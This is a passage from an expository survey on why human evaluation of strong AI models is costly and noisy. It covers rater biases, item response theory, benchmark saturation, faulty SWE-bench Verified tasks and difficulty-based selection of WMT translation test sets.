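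Raters also miss errors. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compared crowd workers' error annotations with experts' on answers from models instructed to be more or less assertive. The crowd workers reported too few factual errors and inconsistencies, and they missed more of them the more assertive the answer sounded. The instruction to sound hesitant also raised the rate of refusal errors from 3.5% to 24%, so the answers differed in more than tone. But when raters scored how assertive each answer was, higher scores still went with higher perceived accuracy.

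If this holds for experts too, it matters most for strong models, whose errors tend to appear in fluent, confident text. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* argues that errors are most likely to slip through when a tired or overly trusting reader skims plausible work.

Length also sways raters. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a large comparison of human and model graders on multilingual answers, found that model graders preferred the longer answer about 60% of the time when it was 40 to 100 words longer, and that people preferred it slightly more often. A longer answer may deserve to win because it contains more. *Style Over Substance* (2023) therefore compared answers with known faults, such as factual errors or excessive brevity. Human judges ranked the correct, full-length answers highest, but all judges favoured longer texts, though experts did so least. The order of the answers also affected decisions.

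Such a bias can easily be larger than the difference under study. If two models are equally good but one wins 60% of comparisons because it writes more, 263 comparisons will usually produce a significant result in its favour, and collecting more judgments would make that wrong conclusion look more certain.

GDPval's graders may have rewarded attractive layouts too. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1's win rate was 14% on plain-text tasks, 46% on PDFs and 48% on slides. But Patwardhan and colleagues caution that the plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations, and a good layout is part of the job when the product is a slide deck. They also tried prompting GPT-5 to check its work and formatting thoroughly. This removed stray black squares that had spoiled over half of its PDFs, and its win rate rose by five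 percentage points.

The style of a response may also have let blinded graders guess which company's model wrote it. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

### Crowd workers, experts and AI assistance

Crowd workers cost less than experts but may measure something different. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), experts agreed with one another at α = 0.80 on consistency, 0.59 on fluency and 0.40 on relevance. Crowd workers agreed with one another at 0.48 to 0.51 on every criterion, which was more than the experts did on relevance. Yet agreement between the two groups never exceeded 0.25. High agreement within a group is therefore weak evidence that its members are judging the right thing.

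*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) reports a similar result for summaries. For consistency, agreement between the crowd's median score and expert scores was α = −0.35, which is worse than chance, and the workers did not distinguish between the four criteria. The criteria overlap with those in *Rating Roulette*, and the ratings may come from the same collection, so it is safer to treat the two results as one piece of evidence.

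*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) suggests that crowd workers do badly even outside the hard cases where experts disagree. Agreement among the human coders in earlier research fell on less reliable tasks, but crowd workers' agreement with those coders was low across all tasks.

Averaging crowd workers' ratings helps when their errors are random. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), experts and lay people rated three qualities of emotional support in chatbot replies.

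| Quality | Two experts | Two lay raters | Lay average and expert average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothe | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Reframe | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Endorse | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.41 |

The table uses different coefficients for lay pairs and expert pairs, so its first two columns are only roughly comparable. Even so, individual lay raters were close to useless on the third quality, while their average tracked the experts' average about as well as one expert tracked another. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) found similar noise in individuals. Its 468 crowd workers provided about five assessments for each of 900 chatbot replies, and a typical worker agreed with the average of the others at only α = 0.32. Buying several cheap ratings can reduce that noise, but it won't reveal an error that none of the raters can recognise.

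*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested another possible way to save money, which is to show raters a model's suggested labels. The experiment involved 410 crowd workers and more than 7,000 annotations on subjective tasks. Workers who saw the suggestions were no faster than the others, but they felt more confident and their labels shifted towards the model's. Using the assisted labels to evaluate models raised some scores by as much as 0.56 on F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1.

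This would be a serious problem in an evaluation, because the model under test could influence the answers it is graded against. The experiment did not include experts, who may be harder to sway. But a rater who consults a chatbot without telling the evaluator could introduce the same bias, and the evaluator would not know to correct for it.

### Must human evaluation keep getting dearer?

The argument that it must has four premises:

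1. As models improve, rivals become harder to tell apart, so each comparison needs more judgments.
2. The models' work gets longer and its errors harder to find, so each judgment takes more time.
3. Fewer people can judge such work, so they charge more per hour.
4. Evaluators still want the same precision and can't save enough elsewhere.

Rival models released around the same time differ little in quality, but the gaps between generations can be large. On GDPval, the top model's share of wins and ties against professionals rose from 47.6% in 2025 to roughly 74% in an updated 2026 summary by Patwardhan and colleagues. About 70 independent comparisons per model would be enough to detect this gap.

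A WMT rater spends a minute or two on each paragraph, compared with 109 minutes for a GDPval task. This difference fits the second premise, but it comes from the choice of tasks. Evaluators could still grade paragraphs cheaply, and they turn to longer work partly because short items no longer separate the best models.

Evidence for the third premise is thinner. Top specialists are expensive, but advertised rates at one point in time don't show whether pay for the same work is rising. Demand is certainly rising. Hornstein and Weinberg, in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, report that one recruiter's annualised revenue from this business grew from $550 million to nearly $1 billion. That growth could come from more hours as well as from higher wages.

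Evaluators may also respond to high prices by accepting less precise results. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models an economy in which scarce expertise and slow feedback make work more expensive to check, while automating it becomes far cheaper. In the model, competitive pressure leads companies to deploy unchecked work. If evaluators behave the same way, the price of a reliable human evaluation could rise while total spending on human evaluation stays flat or falls.

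**Checking can be easier than doing.** Finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, but anyone can multiply them to check the answer. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) attributes this gap to search, because producing an answer requires searching a vast space of possibilities, while checking requires looking at only one candidate. The P versus NP question is whether that search can in general be avoided. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) measured the gap by counting the tool calls AI models made to find answers and to check proposed ones. Most of the research tasks were easier to check than to solve, and the gap grew with difficulty. Some other kinds of task take almost as much effort to check as to solve.

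GDPval partly supports this reply. In its cost analysis, professionals took an estimated 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to grade one, or 27% as long. But if that ratio stays the same, grading time grows with task length. A 40-hour task would take nearly 11 hours to grade, and 1,052 comparisons would take over 11,000 hours. Grading time would stay constant only if the ratio fell as fast as the tasks lengthened.

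Good work may also take the longest to check, because a grader can stop at a fatal error but has to read everything if there isn't one. Outside areas with an exact test, such as formal proofs, the check is only an approximate judgment of quality. *Rubric Curriculum RL* points out that choosing outputs by such a judgment raises their expected quality but doesn't guarantee that any of them is correct.

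*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) argues that a better model lets one person produce many more plausible documents at little extra cost, but someone still has to verify each one. In GDPval, GPT-5 finished tasks 90 times as fast as professionals, but if a professional reviewed each result and redid the failures, the whole process was only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. If every review took 109 minutes, even a model that never failed could make the process at most 3.7 times as fast.

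The reply also leaves out the cost of writing items. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) distinguishes judging a given answer from writing an answer key or rubric, which requires thinking of the acceptable answers from scratch.

**A pass mark may be enough.** A hospital buying software to draft discharge letters may only need to know that a model is good enough, not which of two models is slightly better. Suppose it requires more than 90% of letters to be acceptable. It could have doctors read 103 letters and accept the model if at most five fail. A model with a true acceptance rate of 90% would pass this test less than 5% of the time, and a model at 97% would pass 91% of the time. Better models are cheaper to evaluate against a fixed pass mark. To approve a model at 99.5%, the hospital would need only 46 letters, with at most one failure.

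Judging outputs against a pass mark can also give a very different result from a win rate. GPT-5 beat the human professional on only 39% of GDPval tasks, but the most common verdict on its losses was "acceptable but subpar", and experts rated about 29% of those losses bad or catastrophic. If the other losses and all the wins and ties were fit for use, at least 82% of its deliverables would pass.

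But a pass mark won't help a developer choose between two versions that both pass. Testing against one also becomes expensive when failures are dangerous. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one letter in 1,000 is unacceptable, doctors would have to read about 3,000 letters and find no failures. At 109 minutes each, that would take about 5,400 hours.

The test also relies on the doctors noticing failures. If they miss half of them, a model that fails on 10% of letters will appear to fail on 5%, and it would pass the 103-letter test 59% of the time.

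## Which test items can separate strong models

An expert's time costs the same whether or not their judgments help tell two models apart. If both models handle an item perfectly, the expert confirms a tie and the evaluator learns almost nothing. Evaluators can learn more from the same budget by choosing items that the models are likely to handle differently.

An item's difficulty is how poorly models do on it, while its discrimination is how sharply the result changes with a model's ability. Because these are different properties, a tie among the best models doesn't always mean that a test needs harder items.

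An item that every current model fails can't show which of them is better. It may be so hard that only a future model will solve it, or its answer key may be wrong. The results look the same in both cases.

A yes-or-no question can be worded so ambiguously that every model, strong or weak, passes about half the time. Its pass rate suggests medium difficulty, but its discrimination is zero because a better model is no more likely to pass. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), a dataset of educational problems, lists guessing, ambiguous wording and irrelevant complexity as frequent causes of low discrimination.

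The simplest measure of discrimination is the correlation between models' scores on an item and their scores on the whole test. According to *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025), a low correlation is a sign that the item doesn't suit what the test measures and may need to be removed. The ambiguous question would have a correlation near zero. The correlation can't be calculated for the item that every model fails, because the scores don't vary.

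### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT), which comes from the design of exams for people, combines both properties in one formula. The common two-parameter version is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

where P is the probability that a model passes the item, θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, a is its discrimination, and exp is the exponential function. Ability and difficulty share a scale, whose zero point and unit are arbitrary. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty passes half the time.

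The value of a sets how quickly the pass rate rises with ability. If a = 1, a model one unit above the item's difficulty passes 73% of the time. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) gives a = 2.45 for one of its more discriminating items, so a model one unit above that item's difficulty passes 92% of the time. If a = 0, every model passes half the time, as with the ambiguous question.

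Evaluators start from a table of passes and failures, with a row for each model and a column for each item. A program then searches for the model abilities, item difficulties and item discriminations that best fit the table.

The information that one result gives about a model's ability is

I = a²P(1 − P).

A small gain in ability raises the pass rate by aP(1 − P) per unit of ability, and a single result has variance P(1 − P). The item's information I is the square of that rate of increase divided by the variance. The standard error of the estimated ability is about one over the square root of the total information from all items. The next table shows how many items with a = 1 are needed to reach a total of 10, which gives a standard error of about 0.32.

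| Pass rate | Information per item | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 40 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 48 |
| 85% | 0.13 | 78 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 1,010 |
| 99.9% | 0.0010 | 10,010 |

A set of 1,000 items that models pass 99% of the time carries about as much information as 40 items that they pass half the time. If an expert needs an hour to grade each output, the larger set takes 1,000 hours per model instead of 40.

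The formula is symmetric, so making a test harder helps only up to a point. An item that models pass 1% of the time is as uninformative as one they pass 99% of the time. *CWE-bench* (2026), a set of 250 computer-security tasks, seems to be at a useful level of difficulty for current systems. Its analysis uses a simpler version of IRT that gives every item the same discrimination. On the task of median difficulty, it predicts a 77% success rate for the top group of systems, which includes GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and 42% for the bottom group. It also predicts that even the strongest system would solve 66 of the tasks less than half the time, which leaves room to measure better systems. However, the intervals for the top four systems' estimated abilities overlapped even after four attempts at every task.

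Pass rate alone can also be misleading. Because the formula squares a, an item with a 99% pass rate and a = 5 carries almost as much information as one with a 50% pass rate and a = 1. A high a means that a slightly weaker model would fail the item much more often. The formula measures only information about ability. A hospital that wants to know whether a model fails once in a hundred letters needs to test it on ordinary letters, even if most of them are easy.

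### Where the assumptions fail

*Measurement Induced Confounding* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the two-parameter formula, all of which language models can violate. A more able model must be more likely to pass an item (monotonicity), one ability must explain nearly all the results (unidimensionality), and once that ability is known, the result on one item must not help predict the result on another (local independence).

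Two models with nearly the same total score can have different strengths. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, analysed 1,348 models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. A version of Phi got 3,253 items right and a version of DeepSeek got 3,239. Phi scored 92% on adjective order and 22% on geometric shapes, while DeepSeek scored 56% on both. With 250 items in each task, luck can't explain such large differences. A single ability can't explain them either, because the better model would then be more likely to pass every item.

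On 2,158 items, exactly one of these two models was right. This adds little evidence against a single ability, because two equally able models can disagree on up to half of all items by chance.

In a more extreme case, a model answering yes-or-no logic puzzles got all 122 with the answer "yes" right and all 128 with the answer "no" wrong, as it would if it always answered "yes". Another model did the opposite. Both scored about 50%, which makes them look mediocre at logic, but neither result is evidence of any logical ability. The data come from a 2024 leaderboard of open models, and today's best models are unlikely to do anything this crude.

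Luo and colleagues then estimated how much of each model's score came from doing better on items with particular correct answers. Removing this part moved Phi from 396th place to 814th and DeepSeek from 344th to 97th. It is unclear whether the new ranking is fairer. In a separate experiment with 17 models, a similar adjustment lowered the correlation between the ranking and one based on the full text of the answers, from 0.98 to 0.88.

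A single ability can still be a useful simplification. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, fitted the two-parameter formula to each of six benchmarks separately, and got worse results when they tried several abilities at once. They used the single-ability version to evaluate models at different stages of training. When they scored each model by its accuracy on ten random items, their predictions of its rank on a related test were off by 20.0 places on average. Choosing the ten most informative items for each model and estimating its ability from them cut the error to 10.1 places. With 500 items, the errors were 9.1 and 8.3 places, so the method helps most when items are scarce.

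Monotonicity fails when an answer key is wrong. A strong model answers correctly and loses the mark, while a weaker one may pass by making the same mistake as the key. The formula also allows pass rates close to zero, but a model guessing at random on a four-option question passes about a quarter of the time. A three-parameter version therefore adds a minimum pass rate for each item.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* warns that test items can violate local independence even though a language model doesn't normally remember one item while answering the next. If two items depend on the same obscure fact, a model that knows it will tend to pass both, which makes the test less precise, just as questions that share a reading passage do.

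The estimates also depend on which models took the test. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) finds that three mathematics subjects had the lowest average discrimination in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, but describes this as a property of the items and the models together. It also notes that when discrimination is near zero, the estimated difficulty becomes unstable, because a nearly flat curve has no clear midpoint. Hofmann and colleagues point out that items no model has solved all effectively get the same maximum difficulty, so the estimates can't show which of them to give to a stronger model.

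Discrimination also doesn't carry over well between languages. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared translated versions of MMLU and found an average rank correlation of about 0.10 between an item's discrimination in one language and in another. Translating the English items that best separate models may therefore produce a test that separates them no better than an ordinary one.

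### Items with graded scores

Human raters usually give scores instead of passes and fails. IRT has versions for ordered grades, and *Human- vs. AI-generated tests* (2025) describes one in which each item has one discrimination value and a separate difficulty value for each grade. But these versions need results from many models. Hofmann and colleagues used 102 models to fit even the pass-or-fail version, while WMT25 had people grade roughly 18 systems per language pair.

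A simpler approach, based on the same logic as the information formula, is to value an item for comparing two models at roughly the squared difference between their true scores on it, divided by the variance of the noise. A true score is the average that unlimited raters would give. In the English-to-Japanese experiment described earlier, two raters of the same translation differed by 20 points on average. If the errors are normally distributed, their standard deviation is about 18 points. With the same noise on every item, an item on which one model is truly 18 points better is worth nine on which it is 6 points better.

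It is tempting to pick the items on which scores vary most between systems, but some of that variation is noise:

observed variance = true variance between systems + noise variance / ratings per output.

With two independent ratings per translation, rating noise alone would produce a standard deviation of about 13 points across equally good translations. Choosing items with a large observed spread therefore favours those on which raters disagree. Evaluators can estimate the noise from repeated ratings of the same output and subtract it.

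Automatic scores avoid rater noise but have their own errors. In *Variance-Aware Machine Translation Test Sets*, Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2021) scored the systems from five years of WMT with an automatic metric and kept the 40% of items whose scores varied most. Automatic rankings from these smaller sets usually agreed better with human judgments, but the gains were modest. On WMT16, the average correlation with human judgments rose from 0.83 to 0.88 for BLEU, an older metric that counts matching phrases, and stayed at 0.99 for COMET, a stronger metric. On WMT19, one measure of COMET's agreement with the human ranking got slightly worse.

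Zhan and colleagues found that the selected English-to-German items from WMT20 were mostly of medium difficulty. Across languages, the selected items contained more rare words and proper nouns. For most language pairs the selection favoured short sentences, apparently because all the systems translated long ones poorly. It favoured long sentences for Chinese to English and German to English, which Zhan and colleagues attribute to stronger systems that already translated short ones well. An item that separated systems in 2021 may therefore be far too easy now.

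The same idea can be applied to individual words within a sentence. *Difficulty-Aware Machine Translation Evaluation* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2021) modified an automatic metric to give more weight to words that most systems mistranslated. Among the six best English-to-German systems, this raised the metric's correlation with human scores from 0.20 to 0.97. However, six systems is a very small sample, and among the best German-to-English systems the weighted metric's correlation was only 0.69, compared with 0.88 for a much simpler metric.

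In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) tested keeping only the tasks that earlier systems had passed 30% to 70% of the time. This rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and largely preserved the systems' rankings. Some agreement between the rankings is automatic, because the full set includes the selected tasks. The rule also needs enough medium-difficulty tasks, and SciCode, a scientific coding test, had only four out of 65. A pass rate can't distinguish a good item from an ambiguous yes-or-no question.

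### How test sets saturate

As models improve, pass rates move away from 50% and a test provides less information. If every item has discrimination a = 1, a set of 1,000 items provides 250 units of information at a 50% pass rate and only 10 at 99%. A test set is saturated when evaluators can no longer use it to tell the best models apart.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, add a second condition, that the top scores must be near the highest attainable on the test. They call a test stagnated if the best models tie well below that level. The tie may come from noise or a weakness the models share, and a new kind of model could make the test useful again.

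They studied 60 text benchmarks and compared the gap between the first and fifth models' scores with the standard error of that gap:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, and saturation index = exp(−R²).

The index is 1 if the first and fifth models tie, and near 0 if the gap between them is much larger than the noise. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning an index of at least 0.7. One was Math-500, where the five best scores ranged from 98.2% to 99.2% and the index was 0.92.

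LiveBench had an even higher index, 0.99, with top scores around 79%. By the study's definition, it had stagnated. The index doesn't distinguish stagnation from saturation because it treats the best score so far as the highest attainable. So the 29 benchmarks are those that had stopped separating the top five models, for whatever reason.

The count of saturated benchmarks also depends on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. They make the unusual choice of treating a test of n items as if it had only √n, so that very large test sets don't dominate. This reduces the 500 items of Math-500 to about 22. With all 500, its index would be 0.14, which counts as low saturation, even though the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models would still not be statistically significant. When the calculation uses the full n, only 18% of the benchmarks stay in the same saturation category,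 out of five. Their order changes much less, so the study is better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are saturated.

Age and test-set size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. About 43% of benchmarks from the previous two years were saturated, compared with 55% of those over five years old, though this trend was not statistically significant on its own. Larger test sets were less saturated, partly because the saturation formula uses the standard error, which shrinks as the test set grows.

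Akhtar and colleagues suggest that repeatedly optimising models against a fixed test gradually narrows the gaps between the top scores. Leaked items can speed this up, and a small test stops separating models sooner than a large one. The top scores may also converge because the models have learned to do the task, which is a good outcome.

Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age. Keeping the test data private made no measurable difference to saturation, and Akhtar and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on secrecy alone. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the analysis could easily have missed a large benefit. If two of those four had been saturated, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the saturation rate of private benchmarks would run from 7% to 93%.

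A correlational study like this can show how common saturation is and which properties go with it, but not how long the same benchmark would have lasted if it had been built differently. Expert-written tests may last because experts write harder items, or because teams that can afford experts also check their answer keys. Benchmarks with documented faults were more saturated, but they were also about 20 months older on average, so people had had longer to find the faults. To test the effect of secrecy directly, researchers could write one pool of items, publish a random half and track how quickly each half stops separating new models.

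### Faulty items and false ceilings

Errors in the test can also stop scores from rising, and they account for a larger share of failures as models improve. Suppose that 5% of the answer keys are wrong and that models fail all of those items. No model can then score above 95%. The faulty keys cause about a fifth of the failures for a model that fails 20% of the sound items, but 84% for a model that fails only 1% of them.

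SWE-bench Verified shows how large this effect can be. Its 500 tasks come from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. A model changes the code, and hidden unit tests check whether the change works. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a research group's page about the test, says that 93 developers vetted the tasks, with three checking each one. Epoch AI had estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty.

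In the six months before February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and rejected working solutions over details of the code. One task was to add a feature to a tool that draws diagrams of programs. Its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so a model could add the feature correctly and still fail. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description didn't include. One task described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its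 tests covered three. Another 5.1% of the tasks had other faults.

The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the set. A model that solved every task except these would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. The true ceiling could be higher or lower. Some faulty tasks may be solvable by a lucky guess, and OpenAI did not audit the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably, some of which may have tests lenient enough to pass wrong code. Because the audit excluded those tasks, 59.4% is not an estimate of the fault rate in the full set.

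Models could also get past the ceiling by remembering the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly ask for. The model's reasoning included a statement that the parameter had been added around version 4.1 of the software. All the leading models OpenAI checked could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test, which it had helped create.

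Statistics can help find faulty items. Hofmann and colleagues checked their selections against a version of MMLU in which reviewers had marked the errors. Random sets of 100 items contained 0.75 mislabelled items on average, while sets chosen for high information contained 0.01. This works because a wrong answer key usually lowers an item's discrimination. But this method could miss a leaked item. If newer models are both more able and more likely to have seen the answer, the item will appear to separate strong models from weak ones very well.

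Human graders can avoid some of these faults, since an engineer who reads the code can accept a working solution with an unexpected function name. But contradictory instructions and rubrics that omit a valid answer can still lead them to grade incorrectly. Finding such faults also takes experts, and OpenAI's audit needed at least 828 individual reviews to cover little more than a quarter of the test.

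## Building test sets that show where strong models fail

Evaluators can search existing text for hard test items instead of paying experts to write them. Translation suits this approach because news sites, videos and social media contain far more text than anyone could grade. Evaluators have to guess which texts a strong system will translate badly before paying people to grade the translations.

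By 2024, the organisers of WMT, the yearly translation contest, needed a way to build test sets that show where strong systems fail. In *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty*, Proietti, Perrella and colleagues (2025) found from that year's human scores that the best system in each language scored between 90 and 100 on almost every text. The top English-to-Spanish systems made hardly any errors.

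### Predicting which texts are hard

Proietti and colleagues define a text's difficulty by the score that human raters give its translation. If a system's translations of two texts score 60 and 90, the first text is harder for that system. A difficulty predictor has to rank the texts from the source alone.

Their best predictor, Sentinel-src, is a language model trained on human grades from earlier WMT contests. It takes a source text and outputs the score that a translation of it would probably get. To test it, they compared its ranking of the WMT24 texts with the ranking by human scores, separately for each translation system. They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which is roughly the share of pairs of texts in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The table gives the average over systems and languages. Its last column converts each correlation into the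 share of pairs in the right order, ignoring ties.

| Predictor | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible from the source text alone | 0.224 | 61% |
| Sentinel-src | 0.182 | 59% |
| Text length | 0.121 | 56% |
| GPT-4o | about 0.08 | 54% |
| Rarity of the words | −0.040 | 48% |

GPT-4o's estimates of how much skill each text would take to translate were less accurate than estimates based only on the text's length.

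Even the best possible predictor does poorly because it must give a text the same difficulty for every system and language, but systems struggle with different texts. Proietti and colleagues compared the scores that human raters gave four systems and found a correlation of only 0.15 to 0.22 between any two. Noise in the ratings probably accounts for part of this. Correlations between the systems and a human translator were even lower, at 0.11 to 0.14, so texts that are hard for machines are not always hard for people.

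A weak predictor can still be useful if there is plenty of text to choose from. If scores followed a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.182 would mean that the tenth of texts with the worst predicted scores would score about half a standard deviation below average. In a simulation on the WMT24 texts, choosing texts with Sentinel-src clearly lowered the systems' average score, while choosing by length or with a general-purpose language model lowered it little more than choosing at random.

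Sentinel-src rated "City get a nice easy draw at home" among the hardest texts. The sentence means that a football club called City will play a weak opponent at its own ground, but it never mentions football. One of the easiest texts was the single word "Washington".

### The WMT25 test set

For the 2025 contest, Kocmi and colleagues used a newer version of Sentinel-src that was also trained on the WMT24 grades. They scored every paragraph, averaged the scores for each document and kept the hardest documents. People then read the selected texts and removed any that were garbled. For the speech domain, the organisers collected about 2,700 videos per language and cut a short clip from each. They discarded 90% of the clips and then about two thirds of the rest by hand, which left 59 to 86 per language.

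They could be this choosy only with news, speech and social media, because they had too little text in the other domains. The English literary domain, for example, consisted of the first two chapters of one amateur story. The next table gives the best score by any entry in each domain for translations from English, averaged over the 11 target languages other than Maasai. The best entry was sometimes a human translation.

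| Domain | Selected for difficulty? | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Yes | 82.8 |
| News | Yes | 87.5 |
| Social media | Yes | 89.0 |
| Literary | No | 94.5 |

The literary texts had not gone through the difficulty selection, so the scores don't show that machines are now better at literature than at news. Kocmi and colleagues add that raters who look for errors may give a high score to a translation that is correct but loses the author's voice. Transcription mistakes also help explain the low speech scores. Entrants received faulty automatic transcripts of the videos, while the raters watched the videos themselves. A system that translated a faulty transcript perfectly could still lose points, although entrants were free to work from the audio.

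Selecting texts with Sentinel-src seems to have made the test harder, since even the top systems often scored below 90, which had been rare the year before. But the texts and raters had also changed, so the scores don't show how much of the drop came from Sentinel-src. To find out, the organisers could have added some randomly chosen texts from the same domains and had the same raters grade both sets.

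A harder test doesn't always separate the best systems. In 12 of the 16 language pairs, one entry took first place alone. English to Italian was one of the hardest pairs, with a best score of 79.4, yet four systems tied for first, with scores within 0.7 points of one another.

### Major errors on WMT24 and WMT26

*North Small Translate*, published by Cohere in September 2026, compares an old test set with a new one more directly. Raters evaluated a single strong system on both sets using the same ESA protocol. They found at least one major error in 15.8% of segments on WMT24 and 24.0% on WMT26.

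Seven of the nine languages followed this pattern. The largest increase was for Mexican Spanish, from 14.2% to 34.9%. Italian stayed almost level, falling from 11.9% to 11.5%, and Korean fell from 29.9% to 19.3%.

Comparing systems takes fewer segments when they make more errors. If a rival made a quarter fewer major errors than this system, detecting the difference would take about 1,600 segments per system at WMT24's error rate and about 960 at WMT26's, by the formula for error rates given earlier.

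Cohere's researchers advise caution because the two evaluations took place in different months, with slightly different groups of raters, different labels on the scoring slider and different systems alongside the one they tracked. The raters are probably the biggest concern, since one group in the ESA experiment marked more than six times as many errors as the other on the same translations. Stricter or more lenient raters could also explain the Korean result. Having one group of raters grade a shuffled mix of both test sets would settle the question.

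Roughly one segment in six has a major error, which is also hard to reconcile with the researchers' view that WMT24 is nearly solved. The comparison does suggest that WMT26 is harder, though the lead author helps organise WMT and so has a stake in that conclusion.

### Choosing items on which models disagree

Hard texts help to rank systems only if the systems handle them differently. For *HardMTBench*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro rate about 80,000 pairs of Chinese and English texts for difficulty, specialist knowledge and technical terms, then kept the 10,000 hardest, spread evenly over 12 domains. They tested 22 systems, some of which were the same model with reasoning switched on or off. For Chinese to English, the scores spanned 15.7 points, twice the range on an older general test set, but the five best spanned only 0.7 points, compared with 0.6 on the older set.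 Most of the extra spread came from weak systems doing much worse. A model graded the translations, so human graders might have seen differences that its scores don't show.

The WMT25 organisers therefore added a second step. Once they had all the translations, they measured how much the translations of each text differed in wording, and people graded only the half of the texts whose translations differed most.

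In *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025) compared several selection rules on nine language pairs from WMT23. They used each rule to pick between 5% and 50% of the texts, ranked the systems by their human scores on those texts, and checked how closely that ranking matched the full set's. The table shows how many judgments each rule needed to do as well as random selection.

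| Texts chosen | Using the translations | Using only the source text |
|---|---|---|
| Those on which an automatic metric ranks systems as it does on the full set | 71% | 90% |
| Those with the most varied translations | 77% | 79% |
| Those with the most varied metric scores | 81% | 97% |
| Those with the lowest metric scores | 85% | 107% |

The best rule saved nearly 30% of the judgments, and a similar test on summaries gave about the same saving. This is useful but too little to offset the extra judgments needed as models become closer in quality.

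The bottom row is relevant to the WMT25 method. When the rule used only the source text, picking the texts with the lowest predicted scores was worse than picking at random. Picking texts predicted to produce varied translations worked much better. However, the study ranked systems of all strengths, and hard texts may be more useful for separating the few best.

Hard texts also take longer to grade. When Zouhar and colleagues fixed the estimated grading time instead of the number of texts, most of the improvement came from favouring short texts. Doing this alone raised random selection's agreement with the full ranking by 2.3 points, to 93.9%, and the best selection rule added only 0.9 points more.

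Maximum-discrepancy selection applies the same idea to pairwise comparisons. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2024) used it to compare eight chatbots in *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition*. They collected every chatbot's answers to a large pool of prompts. For each pair of chatbots, a program picked the prompt on which the two answers were least similar in meaning. It then picked more prompts in the same way, but penalized those that resembled prompts it had already chosen. Without the penalty, it might have chosen many versions of one question that all exposed the same fault. The method comes from computer vision research, and *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) extends it to reward models, which score outputs during training.

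People then chose the better answer or declared a tie. A tie between two bad answers doesn't help to rank the chatbots, but it reveals a weakness that both have.

The number of human judgments doesn't depend on the size of the pool. Eight chatbots make 28 pairs, so ten prompts per pair would take 280 comparisons, and a ninth chatbot would add 80. The results also gave a rough profile of each model. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for instance, ranked second in coding but fifth in writing.

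The method works best when dissimilar answers are likely to differ in quality. Two good poems about autumn may have almost nothing in common, so a program that selects prompts for dissimilar answers could fill the test with creative prompts on which neither chatbot is better.

### How selection can mislead

Choosing items that a model gets wrong is unfair to that model. Suppose two equally good models, A and B, each fail 100 of 1,000 items but have only 10 failures in common. If an evaluator builds a test from A's 100 failures, A will score 0% and B will score 90%.

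The bias is weaker when a predictor chooses the items, but it may not disappear. Sentinel-src was trained on the grades of particular systems, and a newer system from the same family may have the same weaknesses. Zouhar and colleagues advise against choosing items by their low average scores, both because of this bias and because of the grading time. Proietti and colleagues checked for bias and found that Sentinel-src's predictions fitted most systems about equally well. The predictions fitted Gemini 1.5 Pro less well than average, so the selected texts might be slightly too easy for it, though this could be chance. Its successor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached the top group in 14 of the 16 language pairs at WMT25. Comparing its lead on the selected texts with its lead on the literary ones would be one way to look for an unfair advantage.

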